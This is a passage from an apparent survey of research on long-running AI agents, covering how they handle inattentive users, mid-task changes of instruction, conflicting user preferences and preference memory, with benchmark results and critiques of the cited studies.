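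If people are going to leave agents running for hours, silence will be normal. Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Calm Agent*, argue that designers should plan for users who give a task only a few seconds of attention at a time. They propose three principles:

- The task should continue, and keep its state, when the user isn't looking.
- Each visit should be short, with a button or a display where the user doesn't need a conversation.
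- On returning, the user should be able to see what is happening, what they can do next and whether the agent needs anything.

Jin and colleagues divide the user's visits by purpose. The user can delegate by giving or revising a goal in words, adjust by using a control such as a pause button, or check by reading the current state. All three use the same record of the task, which holds its goal, constraints, current state, available actions and history. A returning user can therefore see the state of the task without rereading the conversation. The history could also record any guesses the agent made while the user was away.

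In this design, an unanswered question stays attached to its task until the user returns, if the decision can wait. How strongly the agent signals for attention depends on the harm a delay would cause and on what the user is doing. This fits well with the waiting rule. If a choice is easy to undo, the agent can state its assumption and continue without interrupting the user. If an error would be serious but there is no hurry, the agent can show the question silently at the edge of the screen. A loud alert makes sense when an error would be serious and a deadline is close, as with the Lisbon seats.

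Jin and colleagues built a desktop prototype called Orvlet, which shows each running task as a small label at the edge of the screen. The label fades after three seconds if nothing needs attention. A question from the agent appears there without moving the cursor away from the user's work, and it stays until the user reads or dismisses it.

When several tasks need answers at once, grouping their questions means fewer interruptions, but an urgent question may then have to wait for the rest. Jin and colleagues leave this problem open. Theirs is a position paper, and they don't measure whether people make fewer mistakes or lose less time with Orvlet. Their examples are playing music, showing clocks, counting a software project's stars and comparing share prices. A late answer does almost no harm in any of these, so they are much easier cases than a database migration that stops at midnight to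 wait for an answer.

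## Can an agent change course when the user does, halfway through a task?

Current agents can change course, but they often miss part of what the user ends up wanting. In the newest test, five recent models met every requirement in only 28% to 43% of web tasks in which the user added or changed something midway. When the request changes, the agent has already taken some actions, so it has to decide which still serve the user, which to reverse, and what to do about those it can't reverse.

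### Sorting what the agent has already done

Suppose a woman asks an agent to order a £180 coffee machine for her brother Tom in Leeds. The agent has paid but hasn't booked the delivery when she writes, "He's moved to York, and I'd rather get him a grinder."

| What the agent has done | Part of the request it relied on | Group | What to do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a coffee shop that delivers across England | Neither | Keep | Use the same shop |
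| Saved the message for the gift card | Neither | Keep | Attach it to the new order |
| Entered the Leeds address | Address | Undo | Enter the York address |
| Paid £180 for the machine | Item | Undo | Cancel for a refund, less a £5 fee |
| Used a £15 voucher that works only once | Item | Cannot be undone | Tell her it is gone |
| Emailed Tom that a coffee machine is on its way to Leeds | Both | Cannot be undone | Offer to send a correction |

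If she had changed only the address, the agent could leave the payment as it was. So an agent that notes which part of the request each action relied on can find the affected actions without starting over. Before it cancels the machine, it should also check that the grinder is in stock and tell her that switching costs £20, counting the fee and the voucher, because she might rather keep the machine.

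*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) sorts the effects of an agent's tools in a similar way, into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. The address is reversible, and the payment is compensatable because a refund offsets it without erasing it. The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that an earlier action can also remove later options. If the shop had already engraved Tom's name on the machine, for example, it would probably refuse a refund.

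Developers can prepare for some of this. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), the developer pairs each tool with one that reverses it, such as "cancelFlight" for "bookFlight". When an error occurs, the software rolls back the earlier actions and gives the agent a summary of what it did. The design responds to errors, but the same pairs could be used when a user changes their mind, though some actions, such as sending an email, have no tool that reverses them.

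Sometimes the agent doesn't know whether an action went through. Sah and colleagues tested this by letting an action succeed and then dropping the confirmation. Two small Llama models completed 84% of tasks without the fault, but only 47% of those once the fault occurred. When the software simply tried again, it repeated an action, such as charging a customer twice, in 53% of runs. Attaching a key to each request lets the service recognise a repeat. This prevented duplicates where the service supported keys, but only three of the twelve tasks used such a service. An agent whose user interrupts just after it clicks "pay" has the same problem, and should look up the order before cancelling or paying again.

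### Interrupting web agents

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted agents on 165 web tasks, which involved a shop, a shop's management pages, a map, a forum and a site for sharing code. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each request so that the agent would need a later message to get it right. The message could be one of three kinds:

- An addition supplies a detail that the first request left out.
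- A revision corrects a detail that the first request got wrong.
- A retraction drops a requirement that the user doesn't want after all.

The agent first carried out the incomplete or faulty request to the end. The software then replayed the agent's actions up to a set point, normally 60% of the way through, inserted the new message and let the agent continue. The table gives the success rate with the message and, in brackets, the rate in the original run without it. Both rates measure success against what the user finally wanted.

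| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

Each model does about equally well with all three kinds of message. Most successes come within about ten actions of the interruption. But Zou and colleagues didn't test the agents with the full request from the start, so it's unclear how many failures come from the interruption and how many from the tasks being hard.

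Additions changed the number of actions by less than one per task on average for every model. They also made the models write more, from 38 extra tokens per task for Qwen3 to about 1,700 (44%) for Haiku. For most models, additions led to more extra tokens on tasks the model failed both with and without the message than on tasks it got right both times.

Agents often took fewer actions when the user sent a revision or retraction. Opus went from 16 actions to 12 with a revision and from 20 to 12 with a retraction. Without the user's message, the agent was working on a request with a wrong detail or an unnecessary restriction, and may have taken many steps looking for something that wasn't there, so the drop probably doesn't mean that interruptions make agents efficient.

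In another test, the first request needed three later messages of mixed kinds. Average success across the six models rose from 5% with none of these messages to 15% with one, 26% with two and 30% with all three. Zou and colleagues conclude that more interruptions generally help, but that is to be expected when each one brings information the agent needs. It's more useful to compare requests that took one later message to complete with requests that took three. Opus succeeded 52% to 55% of the time in the first case and 42% in the second, while Sonnet and Haiku did about equally well in both. DeepSeek's score fell by only one task with the third message, from 21.2% to 20.6%, but the researchers read this as a sign that later messages can interfere with earlier ones.

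The researchers also varied when the interruption came. When it moved from a fifth of the way through the task to four-fifths, Opus's score rose from 47% to 57%, while Sonnet's fell from 47% to 42% and DeepSeek's from 30% to 24%. The researchers explain this by saying that large models can repair work they have already done, while smaller ones are confused by it. The evidence is thin, because only Opus clearly improved, and three of Haiku's four overall scores match DeepSeek's to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error.

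The errors that Zou and colleagues describe mostly involve details left over from the old request, though they give no counts. In their example, an agent is comparing walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University when the user asks it to start from Randyland instead. The agent may acknowledge the message but leave the old starting point in the "From" field, then report times for the wrong route. Lin and colleagues found similar errors in written answers, but in this example the old detail is on the web page, so the agent has to edit the field and run the search again.

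### Carry on or start again?

*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison and tests newer models. In its 181 web tasks, the user adds a requirement, replaces one, or replaces one only under some condition, such as "If daytime flights cost more than $150 extra, overnight flights are acceptable." DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash met every requirement in 43% of tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 42%, Qwen3.8-Flash in 39%, Claude Opus 5.5 in 36% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 28%. GPT-6.1 Sol took the fewest steps, which may have lowered its score, because a requirement counts as missed if the agent finishes before the user states it.

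The researchers also ran 30 of the tasks that only add requirements with all the requirements given at the start. Averaged over the five models, agents met about 1 percentage point more of the requirements when they received them one at a time, but took about six more steps. So for additions, the low success rates seem to come mainly from the difficulty of the tasks. Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 did 11 to 17 points worse with gradual requirements and Qwen3.8-Flash did 12 to 16 points better, though some of this may be chance, since there were only 15 tasks from each of two sources. The comparison also leaves out replaced requirements, which, unlike additions, can make earlier work wrong.

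Zhang and colleagues then tested, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, what to do when the new message arrives:

| What happens at each change | Requirements met | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent simply continues | 65% | 50 |
| The agent gets one rewritten instruction and continues | 72% | 45 |
| The software clears the conversation history | 65% | 54 |
| The software clears the history and rewrites the instruction | 66% | 53 |
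| The software clears the history and resets the browser | 59% | 60 |
| The software does all three | 52% | 62 |

Rewriting all the instructions so far into one up-to-date request helped, while resetting the browser threw away useful progress. The advice to write an answer afresh after a misunderstanding may not extend to the browser, because a half-finished web task contains searches and filters that may still be right. In the coffee order, the agent would restate the goal as "a grinder for Tom in York" and stay on the shop's site. This was tested with only one model on a subset of the tasks, so it's unclear how general the result is.

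The agents responded sensibly straight after 67% to 69% of the changes, but this didn't guarantee a good result. When they responded sensibly, they met an average of 66% of the new requirements by the end, compared with 60% when they didn't. In one failure, the agent correctly worked out that a cheaper option had become acceptable, then chose the more expensive one.

Zhang and colleagues criticise interrupting agents at a fixed fraction of a run. They instead deliver each change when the agent reaches a particular stage, such as having seen the first search results. In 47% of the tasks they examined, different models reached that stage at points in the run more than 40 percentage points apart. Interrupting every model at 60% would therefore catch one still searching and another nearly finished, which is a problem when comparing them. Real users, however, can interrupt at any stage.

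### Finding the new answer but giving the old one

Search agents have a related problem, which *STEERSEARCH* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) calls answer-target anchoring. The model finds what it needs for the new question but answers an earlier one. For example, a user might ask which team Louis Dunbar played for, then interrupt to ask how many countries that team has played in. The model has to keep track of the team, the Harlem Globetrotters, but must now answer with a number.

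Their remedy is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. A training run works like this:

1. The model reasons and searches Wikipedia for a random number of turns, so it can't learn when to expect an interruption.
2. The software inserts the user's next question and keeps the earlier reasoning and search results.
3. If the model has already answered an earlier question, the software removes that answer, so that the model can't finish early or cling to it.
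4. The model earns its reward by answering the last question correctly.

An optional extra reward gives the model credit for turning towards the new question. A separate program scores how similar the model's reasoning is to the user's messages with the new question included, and how similar it is to the messages without it:

contrast = similarity with the new question − similarity without it

If the two similarities are 0.7 and 0.6, the contrast is 0.1 and the model receives a small bonus. A negative contrast lowers the reward.

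About 60% of the training examples contained interruptions. The baseline, Search-R1, trains the same models to search for the answer to one fixed question. The table gives the share of final answers that exactly matched the expected one after interruptions:

| Model | Search-R1 | SteerSearch | SteerSearch with the contrast reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11% | 31% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 43% | – |
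| Qwen2.5-14B | 35% | 44% | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 37% | 45% | 45% |
| Gemma3-4B | 23% | 32% | 41% |

The training didn't make the models worse at ordinary questions. It also carried over to about 200 conversations written by people, where the share of answers that GPT-5.5 judged correct rose from 12% to 26% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 6% to 30% for Qwen3-4B. Training on a fixed question can even do harm. Qwen2.5-7B scored 22% with interruptions before any of this training, and lower after Search-R1.

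Removing premature answers clearly helped Qwen3-4B. The model scored 7.5 points lower when the software left the old answers and reasoning in place, but only 2 points lower when it left just the reasoning. Thakur and colleagues didn't test the random timing separately. The benefit of the contrast reward is less certain. All six versions they tried helped Qwen2.5-3B, but only one helped Qwen3-4B, and by half a point.

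Interruption may not be the main cause of the original problem. With Search-R1 training, Qwen2.5-3B scores 34% on the test's multi-part questions when each is asked as a single question, 17% when it is split into a list of smaller questions given at the start, and 11% when the smaller questions arrive as interruptions. About three-quarters of the drop therefore occurs without interruption. Qwen3-4B does slightly better with interruptions than with the list. Much of the difficulty seems to be working out which of several questions to answer, whenever they arrive. Still, SteerSearch beat a version of Search-R1 trained on the same lists by 14 points with Qwen2.5-3B and 10 points with Qwen3-4B, so training with interruptions does help.

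### What research systems let users do

A research agent may work for half an hour before it delivers a report. For *InterDeepResearch*, Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight frequent users of such systems. One said they had noticed that the research had gone off course but had to "watch helplessly" until it finished.

Their system shows each search and note as it happens. The user can press a stop button at any time and type a new instruction, which can quote an earlier finding. In the researchers' demonstration, a recruiter looking for founders of new companies stops a haphazard search and tells the agent to find a complete list of companies first. When the agent later invents company names, the recruiter quotes the list and tells the agent to stick to it.

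The system also shortens the agent's working memory after an interruption, replacing most earlier material with pointers to the full text. The agent can still find its old results, but they no longer crowd out the new instruction.

Fifteen frequent users tried the system and rated its support for flexible steering 4.4 out of 5 on average. They compared it with other systems only from memory, so the rating shows that they liked it but not that it produced better research. One user asked to be able to delete material the agent had already gathered and another asked to edit it, which might also help with leftovers.

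*Interaction As Intelligence Part 1* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) directly compares its own system, Deep Cognition, with three commercial ones. Deep Cognition lets the user pause the work, add requirements, change the search terms, favour particular sources and edit the draft. Thirteen graduate students each spent up to 30 minutes with it on a question of their own, then put the same question to the commercial systems. One student began by asking about trends in tools that make AI models easier to interpret, and ended up asking which fields the researchers behind those tools had moved to.

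| Rating out of 5 | Deep Cognition | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Intervening while it works | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Pausing and resuming | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Coverage of the report | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Relevance of the report | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Average of six report scores | 4.1 | 4.3 |

The students found Deep Cognition much easier to steer but rated its reports slightly lower overall. Steering did improve its reports, which averaged only 2.5 without it, so steering may have made up for a weaker underlying system. The students also knew which system they were using, which could have influenced their ratings.

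### When the new instruction is wrong

None of the automated tests includes a mistaken redirection. In Zou and colleagues' tests, the revision contradicts the first request but is always right, and the agent needs it to succeed. Zhang and colleagues also treat the user's latest requirement as the true one, although the agent sometimes has to check whether its condition applies. In SteerSearch, each new question leads towards a known answer. None of these tests would penalise an agent for obeying every new message without question. The contrast reward in SteerSearch might even make a model quicker to follow a bad instruction, because it rewards turning towards the newest message whatever that message contains.

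Neither user study reports what happens when people steer the agent badly. The nearest evidence comes from 22 difficult search questions that Ye and colleagues gave to Deep Cognition. It answered 9 correctly alone, 10 when people with a middle-school level of knowledge steered it, and 16 when graduate-level users did. The benefit of steering seems to depend on how much the user knows, but the exact gap is uncertain with so few questions, and the less knowledgeable users may have given little guidance rather than wrong guidance.

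When an agent doubts a new instruction, it can start with the parts that are easy to reverse. In the coffee order, it can put the grinder in the basket and enter the York address while it asks whether to cancel the machine. If the shop is about to dispatch the machine, after which returning it would cost £25 instead of the £5 fee, the agent may have to decide before the user replies, by weighing the two mistakes as with the Lisbon seats. Here each mistake would waste £20, so the agent should cancel if it thinks she more likely than not meant what she wrote.

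## How can conflicting preferences be settled during a long task?

In the coffee order, the user's new wishes replaced her old ones. In other long tasks, all of the user's wishes still apply, but no available option satisfies them all. The agent has to work out which wishes conflict and which one the user would rather give up, and it should remember the answer for next time. Agents don't yet do this reliably. In the most comprehensive test, the best of five models met every preference in fewer than 30% of tasks.

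### Withheld, flexible, unachievable and triggered preferences

That test is *ACCORD*, which has 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks. In shopping, the agent searches a simulated store with about 1.2 million products and buys one. In travel, it makes two to four bookings, such as a flight and a hotel, and chooses each from about 14 options, only one of which satisfies every preference. Shopping tasks involve about five preferences on average, and travel tasks about eleven.

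GPT-5.1 plays the user and follows a different rule for each kind of preference:

- It reveals a withheld preference, such as a shoe size, only if the agent asks about it.
- It admits that a preference is flexible only after the agent reports trouble meeting it.
- If a preference is unachievable, such as a business-class upgrade for under $150, it names its fallback of $200 only after the agent says the first choice isn't available.
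- It mentions a triggered preference only when the agent brings up that particular feature.

The outcome score is again the average of the scores for the user's preferences, provided the purchase meets the basic goal. The task score also counts unfinished tasks as 0, and a perfect outcome requires full marks on every preference. In travel, the researchers score each booking this way and average the results. The table gives results with an ordinary prompt:

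| Model | Perfect outcome, shopping | Perfect outcome, travel | Task score, shopping | Task score, travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 21% | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.1 | 25% | 6% | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 13% | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17% | 4% | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16% | 6% | 0.62 | 0.63 |

A perfect outcome is rare partly because the agent has to meet every preference. An agent that met each of five preferences 76% of the time, independently, would meet all five only 25% of the time.

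Sonnet's scores differ a lot between the four kinds:

| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.65 |

In travel, an agent that misses a flexible preference still scores between 0.3 and 0.7, which can make these preferences look easiest. If a miss scores 0.5 on average, Sonnet's 0.93 means it met about 86% of them, no better than its result on withheld preferences.

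The researchers call triggered preferences the hardest kind in both domains, but in travel, three of the five models did worst on unachievable ones. The number of options probably explains the difference. An agent choosing among about 14 options has a fair chance of mentioning the feature that matters, but one searching a million products may never come across it. The simulated user also failed to react in about a quarter of the cases the researchers checked where the agent had named the right feature. These mistakes lower the scores somewhat, but not enough to explain a score of 0.23.

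The researchers also tried a prompt that made the agent declare, before each step, whether it was unsure about any relevant preference. If it was, it had to message the user, and if not, it had to act. Sonnet's perfect outcomes rose from 26% to 29% in shopping and fell from 21% to 19% in travel. The paper reports one run per task in the text but three in the results table, so differences this small may be chance. Llama finished 96% of travel tasks with the ordinary prompt but only 23% with the new one, because it kept asking questions until it ran out of turns.

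The researchers say the prompt hardly changed what the agents did, but Sonnet sent 7.5 messages per travel task instead of 4.5. Its score barely moved, so the extra questions weren't much use. The prompt may be part of the reason. An agent can't be unsure about a preference the user hasn't formed, and the prompt forbids an unsure agent from searching first, even though it needs search results to show the user what is available.

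All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### Finding the requirements that clash

An agent has to notice a problem before it can negotiate. *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026) found that human travel agents questioned infeasible requests and proposed alternatives. AI tools rarely did, so travellers often discovered the problem only after they had a plan.

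*QUICKXPLAIN* (Junker, 2004) described a method that developers still use widely to find which requirements conflict. It looks for a conflict set, a group of requirements that can't all be met, though the rest could be if the user dropped any one of them.

Suppose the Lisbon traveller wants a river view, breakfast, a price under €100 and a metro station nearby. Only three hotels have rooms:

| Hotel | River view | Breakfast | Under €100 | Near the metro |
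|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Rodler (2020), in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*, explains the procedure. In slightly simplified form, it works like this:

1. Search with all the requirements. If nothing fits, they conflict.
2. Split the list in half. Keep the first half in force and look in the second half for requirements that belong to the conflict.
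3. Keep only those in force and look for the rest of the conflict in the first half.
4. Split each half again in the same way until single requirements remain. If the requirements in force already conflict without the part under examination, skip that part.

For the four hotel requirements, this takes six searches:

| Search | Hotels found | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| All four requirements | None | There is a conflict |
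| River view, breakfast | C | Price or the metro belongs to it |
| River view, breakfast, price | None | Price belongs to it, and the metro doesn't |
| Price | A, B | River view or breakfast also belongs to it |
| Price, river view | B | Breakfast belongs to it |
| Price, breakfast | A | River view belongs to it |

The conflict set is river view, breakfast and price. She can have any two of them but not all three, and giving up the metro would not help. Dropping the requirements one at a time would have found the same set in five searches, but the method used here saves effort on long lists, where a single search can rule out half the requirements.

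If there are several conflicts, the order of the list determines which one the method finds. The method turns to the second half only when the first half causes no conflict by itself, so an agent that lists the most important requirements first will find a conflict among those if one exists. Fixed facts, such as the dates of the trip, apply in every search.

The method needs a precise version of each requirement and a reliable search, and an agent may not have either. A language model has to turn "not too expensive" into a number, and if it picks the wrong one, the search will find a conflict that isn't there. And a booking site that times out and returns an empty page looks the same as one with no suitable rooms.

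A request may also contain more than one conflict. *A Negotiation-Aware Hybrid LLM Framework for Intent Interpretation and Service Discovery* (2026) describes a system that prepares a few possible changes for each conflict and shows the user all of them at once. The system then merges the user's choices with the original request and checks for new conflicts. A single list of choices suits a user who may not come back for a second round.

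### Choosing what to give up

The conflict set tells the agent what to negotiate about, but it doesn't settle which requirement should go. For that, the agent needs to know how much each one matters and how well the user could live without it. The loss from missing a preference is:

loss = weight × (1 − partial credit)

Suppose the traveller's four preferences count equally, so each has a weight of 0.25. A room without a river view would earn 0.4 on that preference, a room without breakfast would earn 0.7, and a room over €100 would earn nothing. The three hotels then score:

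- Hotel A: (0.4 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.85
- Hotel B: (1 + 0.7 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.925
- Hotel C: (1 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.75

An agent that chooses at random scores 0.84 on average. If it asks which of the three she could most easily do without and she says breakfast, it books Hotel B and scores 0.925. Asking therefore raises the score by about 0.08, not counting the trouble of asking. If she is a noisy user who gives the right answer 70% of the time and otherwise names one of the other two at random, the average score is 0.89 and the gain shrinks to about 0.05.

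Importance and flexibility are separate. If breakfast mattered three times as much to her as each of the other preferences, the loss from missing it would be 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, compared with 0.17 × 0.6 = 0.10 for the river view. The agent should then book Hotel A, even though she is still more flexible about breakfast than about the view.

Users rarely give their preferences as numbers, so an agent has to infer them. Kurmaz (2026), in *AWARE-US*, tested three ways of doing this on about 120 requests for cars that matched nothing in a catalogue:

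- After each answer, the model rates how important that one requirement sounded.
- After the whole conversation, the model divides the total weight among all the requirements.
- The model compares the requirements in pairs, and the one that wins least often goes first.

Models using the second way dropped the right requirement most often, 56% of the time. The first, with extra training, matched the user's overall preferences best, at 48%. Both beat methods that ignore the user's priorities. Still, the test includes requests with two negotiable requirements, where a random guess would be right half the time, and requests with four, where it would be right a quarter of the time. The models were small, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, so stronger ones might interpret the hints better. All three ways depend on users sounding more insistent about what matters more to them, which someone typing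 in a hurry may not do.

### Rules for deciding without asking

An agent can't ask about every conflict, so it needs default rules. Without them, models seem to rely on the order in which preferences appear. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that when two constraints in the same instruction conflicted, models were more likely to follow the later one. A later message may reflect a change of mind, but the order of constraints within one message may mean nothing.

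Three rules are more sensible, though each of them can fail:

| Rule | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| What the user said beats what the agent inferred | She has always booked aisle seats but now asks for a window | She asks for a hotel for two nights, but her flights are three nights apart |
| A specific instruction beats a general one | She likes to travel by train but asks for the 9:15 flight to Porto | She has said never to spend over €500 without checking, then asks for a suite that turns out to cost €700 |
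| This task beats a standing habit | She usually eats early but wants this dinner at nine | She has a nut allergy on file and asks for the satay |

In these failures, the user probably didn't notice the conflict. A traveller who asks for the suite may not know what it costs, and one who orders the satay is still allergic. So a rule is a reasonable default when a wrong choice would do little harm, but when it could do serious harm, the agent should point out the conflict even if a rule appears to settle it.

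The rules can also conflict. Suppose her standing instruction is to book refundable fares for work trips, and today she asks for the cheapest flight to a conference. The standing instruction is more specific, but today's request belongs to this task. Any ranking of the rules will be wrong for some users, so the agent would do better to mention that the refundable fare costs €40 more.

### Keeping a record of preferences

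On a long task, or over many tasks, an agent also needs to remember how it settled earlier conflicting preferences. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) explains that when a system only adds notes, a search returns both of two incompatible preferences, and the agent has no principled way to choose between them. If the notes have no source or date, nobody can trace where they came from.

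A better record gives each preference a source, a date and a status:

| Preference | Source | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels under €100 | Her message | 3 March | Active for holidays |
| Hotels up to €180 | Her message | 20 April | Active for work trips |
| Aisle seat | Her message | 3 March | Replaced by "window seat" on 9 May |
| Vegetarian meals | Inferred from one order | 20 April | Wrong: the meal was for a colleague |
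| Late checkout | Two messages that disagree | 9 May | Unresolved: ask before booking |

The status column separates three cases: a preference that has changed, one that was never right, and two that apply in different situations. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction. A simple "newest wins" rule would treat all three the same way, so the work-trip limit of €180 would replace the holiday limit of €100 and her next holiday would cost too much.

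*MoM* (2026) adds the unresolved state and keeps replaced records as history so that the agent doesn't treat them as current. It explains that this is harder than in an ordinary database because a language model has to decide which old note a new message refers to, and can get that wrong.

The record can also keep count of the evidence. In *TEPA* (2026), each record stores how often later evidence supported it, *s*, and how often evidence went against it, *f*. The estimated reliability is:

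(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

If eight later bookings support "aisle seat" and two go against it, the estimate is 9/12, or 75%. The order of the bookings doesn't affect this estimate, but if the two most recent were for window seats, that would suggest a change of mind. The decision to retire a record in *TEPA* therefore depends on recent evidence.

Even a complete record can go out of date. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) points out that a note can still link to the right source after someone has withdrawn the constraint. A note that reads "€500 limit, company travel policy, 3 March" names a real document, but the company may have changed the limit in April. Before an expensive booking, the agent should check the current policy.

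### What happens when preferences switch

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, tested how well a simpler memory copes with changing preferences. Their agent, built on GPT-4o, works like this:

1. It searches its notes about the user for anything relevant to the request.
2. If it finds nothing that settles the matter, it can ask one question.
3. It acts, and the user corrects it if the result is wrong.
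4. A model decides whether the user's answer or correction contains personal information, and if so turns it into a short note.
5. If a similar note already exists, the model merges the two and overwrites the old text. Otherwise, it adds a new note.

In one example, a user likes Coke but prefers tea when she is sleepy, and later switches from tea to coffee. The agent has to learn the exception without forgetting her general preference for Coke, then update the exception from tea to coffee.

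The researchers ran household tasks with 40 simulated users and shopping tasks with 20. The agents first learned each user's preferences and took a test without feedback. Then the researchers changed the preferences, and the agents learned and took a test again. Every task had four possible answers. The table gives success rates on the two tests:

| Agent | Household, before switch | Household, after switch | Shopping, before switch | Shopping, after switch |
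|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32% | 45% | 28% | 27% |
| Memory, questions only | 54% | 36% | 34% | 56% |
| Memory, corrections only | 68% | 68% | 39% | 67% |
| Memory, both | 71% | 69% | 41% | 70% |

In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the switch than an agent with no memory. Once it had a note, it found nothing left to ask about, so it kept serving the old drink. Corrections solved this, and adding questions to them made almost no difference after the switch. Questions helped mostly at the start, when the agent would otherwise have guessed.

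The shopping results fit this account less well. The agent that could only ask questions improved from 34% to 56%, although its notes should have been out of date. The agents had more practice by the second test, which may have outweighed the harm from old notes. The household tasks also seem to have become easier to guess, since even the agent with no memory improved. So the difference between the two tests doesn't reliably measure how much a switch hurts performance.

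Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of mistakes. Suppose there are *T* tasks, the user's preferences switch *K* times, and a share γ of the tasks is ambiguous. On each ambiguous task the agent asks *k* questions with *m* possible answers. The expected number of mistakes is then at most about:

*K* + γ*T* / *m*^*k*

The first part is one mistake per switch, because the user's correction reveals the new preference. The second part shrinks because each good question divides the remaining chance of error by *m*. Suppose there are 100 tasks and two switches, and 40% of the tasks are ambiguous. With one two-way question per ambiguous task, the limit is 2 + 40/2 = 22 mistakes. With three, the limit is 2 + 40/8 = 7.

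The proof assumes that answers are truthful and free of noise, and that every correction reveals the right action. A noisy user breaks both assumptions. If 5% of tasks end with a mistaken correction, the agent overwrites a good note about five times in 100 tasks. Each overwrite is likely to cause at least one more mistake, so these errors would do more harm than the two real switches. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback. Marking the old note as replaced instead of deleting it would at least let the agent notice when the user switches back.

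A stored answer can also be worth more over several tasks than in one. In an example from *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), asking about a seat preference carries a penalty of 0.15, and the answer adds 0.05 to the value of each booking. One booking doesn't justify the question, but four add 0.20 in total. In the paper's simulated test of 20 tasks per user, about a third of the preferences worth asking about justified the question only through repeated use. An agent that considered only the current task learned 5% of these, while one that counted future tasks learned 80%. However, the model assumes that each user's preferences stay fixed. If the traveller changes her mind after two bookings, the answer has added only 0.10, which is less than the penalty for asking.

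### When an apparent conflict is really learning

All these methods assume that the user already has preferences and the agent's job is to find and reconcile them. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that users often form their preferences during the conversation. Someone buying hiking boots for the first time may not know that boots come in different widths, or that the depth of the tread affects where they can walk safely. If that buyer asks for cheap boots and later wants an expensive pair with a deep tread, the two requests seem to conflict, but the buyer's preference changed as they learned about boots.

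Their model of such a user, CoPref, sorts features into three types taken from economics:

- Users can say what they want from a search feature, such as price, if the agent asks.
- They need to see examples before they can judge an experience feature, such as a neckline.
- They need an explanation before they can judge a credence feature, such as the difference between two fabrics.

The researchers checked this with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could answer a question or ask for examples or an explanation. Nobody answered all ten straight away. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. This is good evidence that a question alone is often not enough, but weaker evidence that the new preferences were real, because the researchers counted any written answer and didn't check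 whether people kept to it.

They then built CoShop, in which an agent talks to a simulated CoPref user for up to five turns and recommends five items. The agent succeeds if the user picks the item that a real customer bought or rated highly:

| Model | Fashion | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
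| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26% | 23% | 8% |

The models could usually find the item if they knew the user's preferences. Sonnet averaged 94% when it received all the preferences at the start, but 28% when it had to learn them in conversation. GPT-5.2 averaged 57% when users could answer any question, and 28% when users also needed examples and explanations.

None of the models explained technical features unless asked. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm things users had already said, and it ended 37% of conversations after two turns. When the agents showed examples, they often described only the features the user already knew about. Replacing those descriptions with ones that listed every feature, which a shop could do without a better model, raised GPT-4.1-mini's average success from 36% to 46%.

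However, CoShop probably exaggerates how often questions fail. It sorts features by comparing each customer's purchases with the catalogue, which produces some odd results. It classes a detachable hood as something all 100 fashion customers must see before they can judge it, and the author's name as something all 100 readers need explained, although most people could answer a question about either.

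Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, tested newer models on a similar problem. A traveller asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8, but would accept 3.3 if meals cost under $30. Few people would think of that trade-off before seeing the restaurants. The agent can ask the simulated user questions or show them possible plans, up to ten times in all. It then rewrites the request, which can now include the trade-off.

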